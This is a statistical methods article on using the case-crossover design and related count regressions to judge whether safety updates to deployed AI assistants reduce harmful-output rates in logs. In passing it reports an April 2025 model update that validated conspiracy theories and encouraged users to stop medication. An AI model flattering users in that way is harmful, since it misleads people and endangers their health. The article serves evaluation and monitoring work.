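# Case-crossover referent selection for before-and-after evaluation of deployed AI safety changes

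## Harmful-output rates and the case-crossover design

The case-crossover design is a method from epidemiology for testing whether a brief exposure, such as a burst of exercise or a day of heavy air pollution, triggers a sudden event such as a heart attack. It uses only people who had the event and compares each person's exposure on the day of the event with their exposure on other days, called referents. Much of the literature on the design concerns how to choose referents, because a poor choice can bias the result.

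Companies that run AI assistants face a similar problem. A developer changes a deployed model to reduce harmful answers, then wants to learn from its records whether the change worked. But the number of harmful answers also changes for other reasons. People may use an assistant differently on a Sunday than on a Tuesday, the news changes what they ask about, and the developer may have altered something else in the same month. Case-crossover studies can control for some of these influences through the choice of referents, without modeling them, which makes the design an obvious candidate. It may not suit this use, however, because epidemiologists developed it for exposures with temporary effects, and most safety changes are meant to last.

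### From a log to a rate

A deployment log is a developer's record of what users typed, what the model replied, when, and which version was running. A safety update is a change meant to reduce harmful outputs. It can be made to the model, a filter around it, the router that decides which model answers, or the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation).

Analysts usually receive logs of only part of the traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, spanning August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and excluded temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, traffic from outside software, and any conversation with a file attached.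 Such a sample would show little of the effect of a safety update that acted mainly on uploaded files.

A grader, which can be a model or a person, then labels the logged outputs as harmful or not under a fixed definition. OpenAI used GPT-5 models as graders, with a separate written instruction for each of 20 categories, and each grader judged only the last assistant turn of a conversation. The harmful-output rate is the number of flagged turns divided by the number examined, usually given per 100,000 assistant turns. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured 110.2 per 100,000 for disallowed sexual content, 63.4 for harassment and 3.7 for unsafe assistance with self-harm. Their sample for that model held roughly 700,000 conversations, so the self-harm figure comes from about 26 flagged turns. Chance alone would typically move that count by about five in either direction, which is enough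 to hide a 10% fall.

When harms are rare, even a few grader errors can distort the measured change. Suppose 10 turns in 100,000 are harmful and the grader flags those plus 10 harmless ones. An update that halves the true rate then lowers the measured rate from 20 to 15 per 100,000, so a 50% improvement looks like 25%. Changing the grader between the two periods is worse, since the measured rate can then rise or fall even if the model stays the same. OpenAI had to recompute GPT-5's scores on a test set of difficult prompts before comparing them with those of later models, because the graders had changed in the meantime.

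Evaluators also need to choose the denominator in advance. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives a worked example on chatbots and self-harm. It restricts the population to conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, then counts, per calendar year, those in which the system encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. OpenAI's self-harm rate uses all assistant turns as its denominator. If the share of conversations about self-harm doubled while the model behaved exactly as before, the framework's count divided by its own population would not change, but a rate over all turns would roughly double. The traffic mix is the make-up of requests by topic, user type and risk, and in a before-and-after comparison evaluators can easily mistake a change in the mix for a change in the model.

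Developers make these comparisons anyway because tests before release miss some problems. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model, in April 2025. Users complained on social media that the updated model validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update by 29 April, about a week later. Tools such as Anthropic's Clio can analyse logs in bulk by sorting chat transcripts into clusters and labelling them. But Dai and colleagues point out that Clio, according to public accounts, works on fixed batches of transcripts, and it is unclear whether it can detect trends over time.

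Comparing the average rate before and after a change is hard to interpret because rates also vary while the same model is deployed. Williams and colleagues plotted weekly rates from OpenAI's data and found that the typical category varied more within the life of a single model than from one model to the next, although the reverse was true among the categories with the largest swings. They caution that OpenAI was also adjusting system prompts and other settings during those weeks, so some of the variation may be the effect of updates. Whatever the cause, a drop in the weeks after a safety update is weak evidence that the update worked until the analysis rules out ordinary fluctuation.

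### How the design works

In *Should We Use a Case-Crossover Design?*, Maclure and Mittleman (2000) describe how the design grew out of work begun in 1988 on why heart attacks peak in the morning. An ordinary case-control study would have compared patients with healthy people, but healthy volunteers are an unusual group, and they are more likely to refuse an interview on a stressful day. The team thought of using afternoon patients as controls for morning patients, and eventually of comparing each patient with the same patient on the day before. Maclure published the method in 1991. It examines whether, in Maclure and Mittleman's words, "something unusual that happened just before" triggered the event.

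Suppose a person's risk of the event on an ordinary day is λ, and exposure multiplies that risk by R. If the event happened on one of two days, one exposed and one not, the chance that it fell on the exposed day is λR / (λR + λ), which equals R / (R + 1). The personal risk λ cancels, so comparing a person with themselves removes the effect of any trait that is the same on both days, such as reckless driving or a genetic risk nobody has measured.

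Maclure and Mittleman give an example from Missouri on alcohol and injuries. Thirty injured people drank on the day of the injury but not the day before, and twelve did the reverse. The estimate of R is 30/12, or 2.5. People who drank on both days, or on neither, contribute nothing to the estimate because their exposure did not differ between the two days. With several control days per person, researchers generally fit a conditional logistic regression, which extends the same within-person comparison.

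In *Suicide Around the Anniversary of a Parent's Death in Sweden*, Grotta, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the calendar version that matters most here to test whether suicide risk rises around the anniversary of a parent's death. They studied 7,694 adults who had lost a parent and later died by suicide. In their example, a suicide occurs on Monday 8 March 2010, and the control days are the other Mondays of that month (1, 15, 22 and 29 March). Suppose the parent had died on 7 March of an earlier year, and exposure means the anniversary or the two days after it. Then 8 March is exposed and the four control Mondays are not. Sex, upbringing and inherited vulnerability are the same on all five days, as is the weekday, and the season is nearly the same.

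Among women, the odds ratio for that three-day period was 1.67 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.62). Among men, the odds ratio for the anniversary and the day before it was 0.57 (0.36 to 0.92). These results deserve some caution because Grotta and colleagues tested 29 overlapping windows for each sex, each at the usual 5% level, and only 16 of the suicides fell on an anniversary itself. The study still illustrates the method very cleanly, partly because nobody chooses the date of an anniversary and the date differs from person to person.

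Columbia Public Health's *Case-Crossover Study Design* lists the conditions that suit the method: the exposure changes over short periods, its effect on risk is brief, and the outcome begins suddenly. Control periods should be close enough to the event that the person's underlying risk is similar, but far enough away that exposure has had time to change.

### Rules for choosing referents

The main rules pick the following days when the index day (the day the case occurred) is again Monday 8 March 2010. The first three rows use weekly spacing, a common choice because it keeps the weekday the same.

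| Rule | Referents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier days only | 15 and 22 February, 1 March | A trend in exposure biases the estimate |
| Fixed distances on both sides | 1 and 15 March | Overlap bias |
| One side, picked at random | Either 1 or 15 March | Few referents; the usual analysis needs a correction |
| All other days | Every other day in the study | No matching on season or weekday |
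| Time-stratified | 1, 15, 22 and 29 March | Less precise than using all other days |

Janes, Sheppard and Lumley (2004), in *Referent Selection Strategies in Case-Crossover Analyses of Air Pollution Exposure Data*, trace how the rules for choosing referents developed. Choosing only days before the index day biases the estimate when exposure has a trend. If pollution is falling year by year, the index day will tend to be cleaner than its referents whatever pollution does to health, and pollution will look safer than it is. In 1998 William Navidi proposed using all other days, before and after, which removed the trend problem but allowed summer days to serve as controls for winter deaths. Bateson and Schwartz then suggested using days at equal distances on either side, which matches the season and, with weekly spacing, the weekday. A later variant by Navidi and Weinhandl draws one of the two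 days at random.

Time-stratified selection, which Lumley and Levy introduced in 2000, divides the calendar into fixed blocks, or strata, before anyone looks at the cases. One stratum might be all the Mondays of March 2010. The referents for a case on any of those Mondays are the other Mondays in the block, so a case on 1 March and a case on 29 March have the same set of days under comparison. When referents are instead chosen at equal distances before and after the case, the set moves with the case. This movement is the source of overlap bias, an error that arises when the standard analysis does not match the rule that chose the referents.

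Researchers were slow to adopt time strata. Janes and colleagues reviewed 19 air-pollution studies published by mid-2004 and found that 63% used days at fixed distances before and after the event, while 26% used time strata. Janes and colleagues recommended time strata, which are still in use. *Bayesian spatio-temporal exposure modelling of air pollution in Rome, Italy* (2026), for example, matches each death with the other days that fall on the same weekday in the same month and year.

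### Applying it to a safety update

The design is now used well beyond hospitals. Maclure and Mittleman suggested that it could in theory find triggers of engineering failures, and *Do In-Match Hydration Breaks Alter Match Momentum?* (2026) applies it to football, comparing periods within the same World Cup match. Searches of the web and of the medical and preprint databases found no published study that applies it to an AI safety change. The method described below is therefore derived from epidemiological theory and has no track record.

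When the case-crossover design is applied to harmful-output rates, each harmful output is a case, and its index day is the day it appears in the log. The exposure is the version being served, with or without the safety update, and the referents are other days. Suppose a developer switches on a new filter on Wednesday 10 June 2026, and a harmful output appears in the log on Monday 8 June. The time-stratified referents are the Mondays 1, 15, 22 and 29 June. The filter was off on the index day and on 1 June, and on for the other three. If the filter works, harmful outputs should occur on Mondays with the filter off more often than the calendar and the volume of traffic would predict. A harmful output in July provides no information about the filter's effect, because the filter is also on for every possible referent.

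The case-crossover design also works for an update meant to prevent events. Maclure and Mittleman call a protective exposure a deterrent and analyse it in the same way as a trigger. A deterrent has a rate ratio below 1; a value of 0.90 would mean a 10% reduction. They add that the design cannot distinguish an avoided case from a deferred one. This seems to be a real concern with chatbots, because a user who is refused on Monday may reword the request and succeed on Tuesday.

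A safety update differs from the Swedish exposure because it usually reaches all users at once. In Sweden each person had their own anniversary, so on any given date some people were exposed and others were not. Air pollution is also a shared exposure, and Janes and colleagues treat it as a single series for everyone. Self-matching still removes fixed differences between users, but it does not control for anything else that changed for everyone on 10 June.

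Studies of pollution can defensibly use days after a death as referents, largely because deaths do not affect pollution levels. Harmful outputs, however, can affect when developers change their models. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update because of what users were reporting, and a company may well ship a new filter because harmful outputs have just spiked. Rates that spike for a passing reason tend to fall on their own, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute that fall to the filter.

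Harmful outputs also recur, whereas the usual statistical model allows each person one rare event. The method can still be used with recurrent events, and Maclure once applied it to 33 fainting episodes in one man, his father. But a single determined user can produce dozens of harmful outputs in an afternoon, and counting them as independent cases would greatly overstate the estimate's precision. OpenAI graded only the last turn of each sampled conversation, which limits the problem within conversations but not across a user's many conversations.

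The largest difference from the medical setting is that a developer knows how much opportunity for harm each day offered, because the log records how many outputs the model produced. Epidemiologists often lack this information. Maclure and Mittleman discuss a study in Dundee of prescription drugs and car crashes that counted control days whether or not the person had driven. They estimate that if people had not driven on one control day in ten, that alone might explain why several of the drugs appeared mildly protective, with relative risks between 0.85 and 0.93. They also criticize a study of racehorse injuries for using months as the base instead of distance run, since a horse that runs twice as far has twice the chance of injury. An analysis that ignored the number of outputs would report a 20% fall in harmful outputs whenever traffic fell by 20%. A traffic offset corrects for this by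 adding a term to a count model that adjusts each day's harmful outputs for the number examined. But once the analyst has daily totals for both, it is unclear what the case-only design still adds.

Permanent changes are a harder problem for the case-crossover design, because it needs people who cross between exposed and unexposed time. Maclure and Mittleman accept a single irreversible change, such as the death of a spouse, provided its effect on risk wears off. GPT-4o's April 2025 update would have fit the design better than most changes to a deployed model, because it was withdrawn after about a week. A lasting safety update takes effect once, for everyone, and its developer hopes the effect never fades. Maclure and Mittleman classify a comparison in which a whole population crosses once, at the same time, as a before-and-after study or an interrupted time series.

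## Why same-weekday referents cancel a weekday cycle

A before-and-after comparison can mislead just because the two periods contain different days of the week. Suppose that in June 2026 an assistant produces 10 million turns each weekday, of which 40 per 100,000 are harmful, and 7 million turns each weekend day, of which 60 per 100,000 are harmful. The developer switches on a safety update on Monday 15 June and compares the five days before the update with the first five days it is active.

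The earlier period, 10 to 14 June, runs from Wednesday to Sunday. It contains 44 million turns and 20,400 harmful outputs, a rate of 46.4 per 100,000 turns. The later period, 15 to 19 June, runs from Monday to Friday, so it has no weekend. If the update does nothing, the later rate is 40 per 100,000 and the developer sees a 14% fall. If the update cuts the rate by 10%, the apparent fall is 22%.

Adjusting for traffic does not remove this error, and in the example it makes the error larger. If the update has no effect, the raw count of harmful outputs falls by only 2%, from 20,400 to 20,000, because low weekend traffic happens to offset most of the high weekend rate. Dividing by the number of turns removes that offset and leaves the full difference between weekday and weekend rates.

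### How the weekday term cancels

The usual model behind the case-crossover design gives user i a hazard (the risk of an event at a given time) on day t of

λ_i · exp(βx_t)

where λ_i is the user's own baseline risk and x_t is 1 on days with the update and 0 on days without it. The rate ratio is exp(β). A weekday cycle adds a term w_t, which has one value on every Monday, another on every Tuesday, and so on:

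λ_i · exp(βx_t + w_t)

Now take a stratum S and suppose the user produced exactly one harmful output in it. If such events are rare, the probability that it fell on day t is that day's share of the user's total risk over the stratum:

λ_i · exp(βx_t + w_t) / Σ_s λ_i · exp(βx_s + w_s)

The sum runs over every day s in S. The baseline λ_i cancels, as in the earlier comparison of two days. If all the days in S are the same weekday, exp(w_t) multiplies every term, above and below the line, so it cancels too. What remains is

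exp(βx_t) / Σ_s exp(βx_s)

The analyst does not have to estimate how much worse Sundays are than Tuesdays. If S mixed weekdays, the w terms would differ from day to day and stay in the formula.

Multiplying this last expression over all the harmful outputs gives the conditional logistic likelihood. The estimate of β is the value that makes it largest, and setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the estimating equation:

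Σ_i [ x(t_i) − x̄_i(β) ] = 0

Here t_i is the index day of case i, and x̄_i(β) is the average exposure over that case's stratum, with each day weighted by exp(βx_t). For an exposure that is either on or off, the first part of the equation counts the harmful outputs that occurred with the update on, and the second part is the number expected if the rate ratio were exp(β). The estimate is the rate ratio at which the two are equal.

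If the update cuts the rate by 10%, Mondays June 1 and 8, 2026 have 4,000 harmful outputs each, and Mondays June 15, 22 and 29 have 3,600 each. So 10,800 of the 18,800 Monday cases fall on updated days. With a rate ratio R, the equation gives an expected share of 3R/(3R + 2), which equals 10,800/18,800 when R = 0.90. The Sundays also give 0.90, although their baseline rate is 50% higher.

A developer could get the same answer more simply by comparing whole weeks. The weeks of 8–14 June and 15–21 June each contain five weekdays and two weekend days, and the rate falls by 10%, from 44.4 to 39.9 per 100,000. A weekly cycle alone is therefore not a reason to use a case-crossover analysis. However, same-weekday strata are less affected by missing days. If the log for Sunday 21 June were missing, the whole-week comparison would show a fall of 14%, because the later week would lack a high-risk day.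 The stratified comparison would lose one Sunday but still show a fall of 10%.

### Why the strata must not move with the case

Referents exactly seven days before and after the index day fall on the same weekday, so w_t cancels in the standard formula for them too. However, they are subject to overlap bias. In *Bias in the Case-Crossover Design*, Lumley and Levy (1999) describe finding this bias while running simulations for a study of particulate pollution and cardiac arrest in Seattle. Smaller biases remained after they had removed the large ones from season and trend, so they re-examined the theory.

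The derivation above assumed that the index day could be any day in S. With one referent a week before and one a week after, S is {t − 7, t, t + 7} and the index day is always in the middle. The set therefore determines the index day, so the conditional probability is 1 for every value of β, and the conditional likelihood contains no information about the update. The set itself varies from case to case. Its likelihood has the same numerator, exp(βx_t), but the denominator sums over every day in the study, so using it would require modeling season and weekday after all. In practice, analysts have applied the standard equation anyway, as though they had fixed the strata beforehand.

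*Overlap Bias in the Case-Crossover Design, With Application to Air Pollution Exposures* (Janes, Sheppard and Lumley, 2004) sorts referent rules by which analysis is valid for them. The paper calls a rule localizable if comparisons within the sets of days can give an unbiased estimate. Symmetric referents and referents at fixed distances before the event are not localizable. A localizable rule is also ignorable if the analyst can disregard how the referents were chosen and run an ordinary conditional logistic regression. Time-stratified selection has both properties, as does Navidi's rule of using all other days, which amounts to a single large stratum.

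Picking one of the two symmetric days at random gives a rule that is localizable but not ignorable. Cases at either end of the study have only one possible referent instead of two, and this difference enters the likelihood. Janes and colleagues show that adding a term of log 2 to the regression for these cases corrects the problem.

With time-stratified referents, the estimating equation has expectation zero whatever pattern the exposure follows. Within a stratum, cases fall on each day in proportion to exp(βx_t), so the expected exposure on index days is the average of x_t with those same weights, which is what the estimating equation subtracts. With symmetric referents, each day has its own referent set and its own denominator, so the terms generally do not cancel.

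In their review of referent rules, Janes and colleagues demonstrate this on a series of ten days. In one version the exposure is on only for days 2 to 5, much like an update that a developer soon withdraws. If the exposure has no effect, cases are equally likely on all ten days, and 40% of them fall on exposed days. The symmetric rule here uses the day before and the day after, but day 1 has no day before it, so its only referent is day 2. The average exposure in the ten comparison sets is 1/2, 2/3, 1, 1, 2/3, 1/3 and then four zeros, or 41.7% overall. Cases therefore seem to fall on exposed days slightly less often than expected. In a very large sample, the standard regression would give a rate ratio of about 0.83, a spurious 17% reduction. Time strata of two and three days give an expected share of exactly 40%, so there is no bias.

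The size of the error depends on the exposure pattern in ways that are hard to guess. If the exposure is on every day except days 3 and 7, the symmetric rule gives no bias. Janes and colleagues report a large bias when day 5 is also off, but their formula gives a smaller one. According to the formula, there is no bias if the exposure has no effect, and the rule overstates a small nonzero β by about 29%. Janes and colleagues looked for an intuitive explanation of overlap bias and concluded that there isn't a satisfactory one.

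When the exposure has no effect, the bias comes only from the ends of the series and shrinks quickly as the series gets longer. It shrinks more slowly when there is a real effect, and doesn't shrink at all for a permanent update. With referents seven days either side of each case, only cases within a week of the switch have referents on both sides of it, so adding more months doesn't reduce the bias. In the June example, the estimated reduction is 7.6% when the true reduction is 10%.

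| Comparison in the June example | Fall shown if the update does nothing | Fall shown if the true cut is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10–14 June with 15–19 June | 14% | 22% |
| 1–14 June with 15–30 June | 1% | 11% |
| Referents 7 days before and after | 0% | 8% |
| Same-weekday strata within June | 0% | 10% |
| 8–14 June with 15–21 June | 0% | 10% |

Longer periods reduce the weekday error, because two weeks on either side of the update can be out of balance by only a day or two. The remaining error of about one percentage point would still matter if the update had a small effect.

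Air-pollution researchers generally regard overlap bias as minor, and Janes and colleagues agree that it is usually small. They still recommend avoiding it, because nobody can tell its size or direction before seeing the exposure series, and avoiding it takes little effort.

### The same estimate from a count regression

The time-stratified analysis has an exact equivalent that never mentions cases and referents. Let Y_t be the number of harmful outputs on day t, and fit a Poisson regression (the standard model for counts) with a separate level α_S for each stratum:

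expected Y_t = exp(α_S + βx_t)

Fitting α_S makes the predicted total for each stratum equal the actual total, N_S. The predicted count for day t is then N_S · exp(βx_t) / Σ_s exp(βx_s), which divides the stratum's harmful outputs among its days in the same proportions as the conditional likelihood. The equation for β is the one given earlier, summed by day instead of by case, so the two methods must give the same estimate.

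Lumley and Levy worked through this algebra for the single-stratum design. Lu and Zeger (2006), in *On the Equivalence of Case-Crossover and Time Series Methods in Environmental Epidemiology*, point out that analysts can check a case-crossover model with the ordinary diagnostics for count regressions.

Armstrong, Gasparrini and Tobias (2014), in *Conditional Poisson models*, confirmed the equivalence on daily deaths and ozone in London from 2002 to 2006. They grouped the days into 420 strata by year, month and weekday, then fitted a conditional logistic regression, a Poisson regression with an indicator for every stratum, and a conditional Poisson model, which fixes each stratum's total instead of estimating its level. All three models gave an estimated increase in deaths of 0.34% for each extra 10 micrograms of ozone per cubic metre, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03% to 0.65%.

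The count version was also easier to set up. Conditional logistic regression needs a data set that repeats every day as a referent for the cases on each of the other days. London had 198, 204, 167 and 169 deaths on the four Sundays of January 2002. Even in a compressed layout, conditional logistic regression needs sixteen rows to represent them, while the Poisson models need four.

For AI logs, the more important advantage of a count model is that it can include a traffic offset, which Armstrong and colleagues note conditional logistic regression does not easily allow. The expected number of harmful outputs on day t becomes n_t · exp(α_S + βx_t), where n_t is the number of turns examined that day. Many health studies hardly need an offset. *Extreme heat and pediatric health in a warming world*, a study of emergency visits in Ontario, leaves out a population offset because the number of residents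 barely changes from week to week. Traffic to an assistant may change a good deal. If it were 5% higher on the updated days of June, an analysis of counts alone would estimate a rate ratio of 0.945, a 5.5% reduction, when the true reduction was 10%.

*Application of Case-Crossover Methods to Investigate Triggers of Preterm Birth* (Darrow, 2010) describes the same problem in medicine. If more women are in late pregnancy at the end of June than at the beginning, preterm births will rise through the month along with the temperature. Heat would then appear to trigger preterm birth even if it had no effect and Mondays were compared only with other Mondays. A count of women at each stage of pregnancy would correspond to the number of turns in a log.

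A count model can also show when the data are noisier than the standard analysis assumes. Ordinary Poisson and conditional logistic models treat events as independent, given the exposure. But a news story or a newly popular jailbreak can affect many users on the same day, which makes the counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts (overdispersion). When Armstrong and colleagues allowed for overdispersion in the London data, the interval for ozone widened to run from −0.03% to 0.70%, which includes zero. When they also allowed for correlation between neighbouring days, the estimate fell to 0.27%.

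Overdispersion could be a much bigger problem in deployment logs because the counts can be so large. *Case-crossover designs and overdispersion with application in air pollution epidemiology* (Perreault, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adds a random effect that everyone shares on a given day and derives the resulting variance. With 4,000 expected harmful outputs a day and shared disturbances of about 5%, the variance is 11 times the Poisson value, so a standard analysis would report confidence intervals less than a third as wide as they should be. With 25 flagged outputs a day, the same disturbances would add only about 6% to the variance. A developer who grades the entire log therefore has more reason to worry about overdispersion than one who grades a small sample.

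### Whether the design adds anything to regression

*On case-crossover methods for environmental time series data* (Whitaker, Hocine and Farrington, 2007) argues that researchers should use time series regression instead of the case-crossover design for shared exposures. It distinguishes symmetric referents, which follow the logic of a case-control study, from time strata, which follow the logic of a cohort study. Symmetric referents give unbiased results only if the exposure series is exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the order of the days would not change its statistical behaviour. Time strata avoid overlap bias but can still be severely biased if risk changes with the season inside a stratum. Researchers can extend the method to deal with this, but Whitaker and colleagues consider regression more flexible.

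The standard analysis is biased if the referents move with the case. Keeping them in fixed strata makes the analysis equivalent to a regression, as the equivalence result shows. The objection is especially strong for a permanent safety update, because every day without the update comes before every day with it, so the series is far from exchangeable.

The usual defence of the design is its simplicity. In a flexible regression, the analyst must choose how closely a smooth curve should follow changes in risk over time. Carracedo-Martínez, Taracido and colleagues (2010), in *Case-Crossover Analysis of Air Pollution Health Effects*, note that researchers disagree about how to choose, and that a poor choice can bias the result. Matching replaces the curve with an easily explained rule that compares Mondays with other Mondays in the same month. Darrow is uneasy about adding a smooth time curve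 to a case-crossover analysis, because the design relies on baseline risk being roughly constant over a short enough period.

Another defence is that data on individual cases make it easy to test whether an effect differs between kinds of people, but only 13.6% of the applied studies that Carracedo-Martínez and colleagues reviewed did so using individual characteristics. Armstrong and colleagues see little benefit from the count model when each person has their own exposure history and only one event, and regard conditional logistic regression as the natural choice there. A safety update that reaches everyone at once is the opposite case, because everyone shares the same exposure history.

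Same-weekday strata are simple for the analyst to use, but they imply a complex model. Perreault and colleagues point out that the strata imply a separate time trend for each day of the week. A typical regression has one trend plus a constant adjustment for each weekday. Over the five years of London data, the strata imply 420 separate levels, whereas a regression with 60 monthly levels and six weekday adjustments would need 66 terms. The extra flexibility is useful if the difference between Sundays and Tuesdays changes over the year, and mostly wasted otherwise. In a single month such as June 2026, the two approaches are equivalent because both reduce to one level for each weekday.

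Whitaker and colleagues' conclusion seems right for deployment logs. The developer has daily counts, daily denominators and one exposure series, so a count regression with a traffic offset can do whatever the case-crossover analysis does and also allow for overdispersion. The case-crossover literature's rule for forming strata is still worth keeping, as is the habit of fixing that rule before looking at the results. Janes and colleagues found that several air-pollution studies had reported multiple analyses, each with a different referent rule. They advise against this because it invites researchers to prefer the rule that gives the largest effect.

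### What the cancellation requires

The weekday term cancels only if it has the same value on every day in the stratum. Perreault and colleagues give the general condition that, apart from the exposure and anything else in the model, a person's risk must be about the same on all the days compared. Days that share a weekday may not meet this condition. Friday 19 June is Juneteenth, a public holiday in the United States, but the June example treats it as an ordinary working day. Suppose the whole service behaved that day as it does at weekends, and the update had no effect. The rate would then be 48.2 per 100,000 on Fridays with the update and 40 on Fridays without it. Across all seven weekdays, from 1 to 28 June, a same-weekday analysis with a traffic offset would show a rise of about 3%. Dropping the holiday or giving it its own term would solve the problem.

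The model also assumes that weekday effects multiply the rate. In the example, a 10% reduction takes the weekday rate from 40 to 36 per 100,000 and the weekend rate from 60 to 54, so the weekend rate is 1.5 times the weekday rate with or without the update. If the extra 20 per 100,000 at weekends came from a type of request that the update does not affect, the weekend rate would fall only to 56, a 6.7% reduction, and the combined estimate would be 9.0%. An update that does nothing would still show no effect, because the baseline cancels within each stratum, but the assumption does affect the estimated size of a real effect and whether one number can describe it for every day of the week.

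The single estimate averages the update's effects across days, weighting each day by its usual number of harmful outputs. This weighting matters more when the weekday and weekend effects differ more. Suppose the update cuts the weekday rate by 10% and has no effect at weekends. Same-weekday strata over the four full weeks from 1 to 28 June then give a combined reduction of 7.0%. Weekends have 22% of the turns but 30% of the harmful outputs, so they lower the estimate more than they would if days were weighted by turns. Adding 29 and 30 June raises the estimate to 7.2%, even though the update is no more effective, because the Monday and Tuesday strata each gain an updated day. A developer who quotes the figure should therefore say which days it includes.

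The 7.0% figure is the fall in harmful outputs over a normal week, which is the right number for many purposes but a poor guide to what the update does on a Saturday. The analyst can estimate the weekday and weekend effects separately by adding a term that equals 1 only on weekend days when the update is on. The average difference between weekends and weekdays has cancelled, but this term still varies within the Saturday and Sunday strata because the update is on for only some of those days. In the example, the analyst would recover a 10% reduction on weekdays and none at weekends, though the weekend estimate would be less precise because it uses only the weekend data.

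## What the design can estimate when a safety change is permanent

The June example gives a clean answer partly because the update arrives mid-month, so each day of the week occurs at least twice before it and at least twice after. If the developer had switched the update on two weeks earlier, on Monday 1 June, the same analysis would have given no estimate. The update would have been on for all of June and off for all of May, so no stratum would have contained days both with and without it.

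### Only strata that straddle the switch count

A permanent safety update is a step exposure, off before a given date and on from then on. If the exposure x_t is the same on every day of a stratum, the conditional probability exp(βx_t) / Σ_s exp(βx_s) equals one divided by the number of days, whatever the value of β, so the stratum contains no information about the update's effect. Janes and colleagues use this fact in the algebra for their ten-day example, where any set of days with constant exposure drops out.

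A stratum contributes to the estimate only if exposure varies within it. Ozone rises and falls all year, so nearly every stratum contributes. A permanent safety change switches exposure only once, so only strata from the month of the switch can contribute. If the switch happened in June, a developer using same-weekday monthly strata gets the same estimate from three years of logs as from the June logs alone.

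The date of the switch then determines how much of June is useful. If the switch falls on any date from 8 to 24 June, every day of the week occurs both before and after it. If it falls on Monday 29 June, only Mondays and Tuesdays do, so the estimate compares just two days with the update, 29 and 30 June, with the eight earlier Mondays and Tuesdays.

Suppose a grader examines a sample of the log and flags about 25 outputs a day before the update, and the update cuts that rate by 10%. The 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio would typically run from 0.78 to 1.04 if the switch came on 15 June, and from 0.65 to 1.24 if it came on 29 June. Grading the full log would reduce the chance error in each day's count but would not add days. At 4,000 harmful outputs a day, the standard interval for the 29 June switch would be 0.88 to 0.92, but allowing for shared daily disturbances of 5% would widen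 it to about 0.83 to 0.98.

### The estimate in closed form

A step exposure simplifies the mathematics a good deal. Within one stratum, let N₀ and N₁ be the numbers of outputs examined before and after the switch, and Y₀ and Y₁ the numbers of those that were harmful. The Poisson model with a traffic offset gives

expected Y₀ = N₀ · e^α and expected Y₁ = N₁ · e^(α + β)

where e^α is the stratum's harmful-output rate without the update. Now hold the total, Y₀ + Y₁, fixed. Armstrong and colleagues note that conditioning a Poisson model on stratum totals turns it into a multinomial model. With only two groups of days, before and after, the multinomial is a binomial. Each harmful output in the stratum falls after the switch with probability

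N₁ · e^β / (N₀ + N₁ · e^β)

The level α has cancelled. Setting this probability equal to the observed share, Y₁ / (Y₀ + Y₁), and solving for e^β gives

e^β = (Y₁ / N₁) / (Y₀ / N₀)

This is just the rate after the switch divided by the rate before it. On the Mondays in the June example, there were 8,000 harmful outputs in 20 million turns before the switch and 10,800 in 30 million turns after it. The rate fell from 40 to 36 per 100,000 turns, so the ratio is 0.90.

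The Mantel-Haenszel rate ratio, a standard way of combining strata, needs no model-fitting software:

Σ [Y₁N₀ / (N₀ + N₁)] / Σ [Y₀N₁ / (N₀ + N₁)]

Both sums run over the strata, and a stratum that lies wholly before or after the switch adds zero to each. In the June example, the Mondays add 4,320 to the numerator and 4,800 to the denominator, the Sundays add 3,780 and 4,200, and the combined ratio is again 0.90. Conditional likelihood weights the strata slightly differently when their ratios differ, but for effects of this size the two methods should give nearly the same estimate.

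The formula does not involve individual users or referents chosen for each case. For a permanent update that reaches everyone at once, the time-stratified case-crossover design is a before-and-after comparison that matches on weekday and covers at most one calendar month.

### Trends that look like an effect

Suppose the update does nothing, but the harmful-output rate is falling by 2% a week for an unrelated reason, perhaps because users are losing interest in a jailbreak. Each weekday from Wednesday to Sunday has two June dates before the switch and two after, and the later pair comes two weeks after the earlier pair. The rate ratio for these strata is 0.98², or about 0.96. Mondays and Tuesdays have an extra date at the end of the month, which lowers their ratio to 0.95. The combined estimate is a 4.3% reduction. If the update cut the rate by 10% with the same trend, the estimate would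 be 13.8%.

Like Whitaker and colleagues, Braeye and Hens (2020) warn in *Optimising the case-crossover design for use in shared exposure settings* that time strata remain open to confounding when the risk has a trend as well as the exposure. Bias arises if events are more likely on some days of a stratum than on others and those differences line up with a trend in the exposure. Janes and colleagues write that time-stratified selection avoids time-trend bias because the referents follow no pattern relative to the index day, but their argument concerns a trend in exposure and assumes that the underlying risk is steady within a stratum.

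In pollution data, errors of this kind can partly cancel. When risk is falling, pollution looks harmful if the dirtiest days come early in the month and protective if they come late. With a step exposure, the errors cannot cancel in this way. They all have the same sign because, in every informative stratum, all the days with the update come after all the days without it.

Braeye and Hens add that a linear trend does not bias the estimate when referents are at equal distances on both sides of the case, except near the ends of the study period. A permanent update removes this protection too, because the exposure never returns to its earlier value. With referents seven days before and after the case, the 2% weekly fall would produce a false reduction of 1.5%.

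If the exposure returns to its original level, the problem nearly disappears. Suppose the developer had the update on only from 8 to 21 June, the middle two weeks of the period from 1 to 28 June. The days with and without the update would then have the same average date, so the 2% weekly fall would cause an error of only 0.04%.

A permanent change is also easier to study when it reaches different groups on different dates. Armstrong and colleagues describe research on 20 mph zones in London, which covered about 300,000 street segments and 900,000 injuries. The zones began on different dates, so the analysts could estimate London-wide changes while comparing each street with itself. A developer who updates everyone on the same day has no comparison series for estimating such background changes.

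### Traffic growth and the limits of the offset

Growing traffic creates a similar bias in the opposite direction if the analyst counts harmful outputs without dividing by the number examined. Suppose traffic grows by 3% a week and the update has no effect. Harmful outputs then grow at the same pace, and a count-only analysis of June would show a 6.6% increase. A real 10% reduction would look like a 4% reduction.

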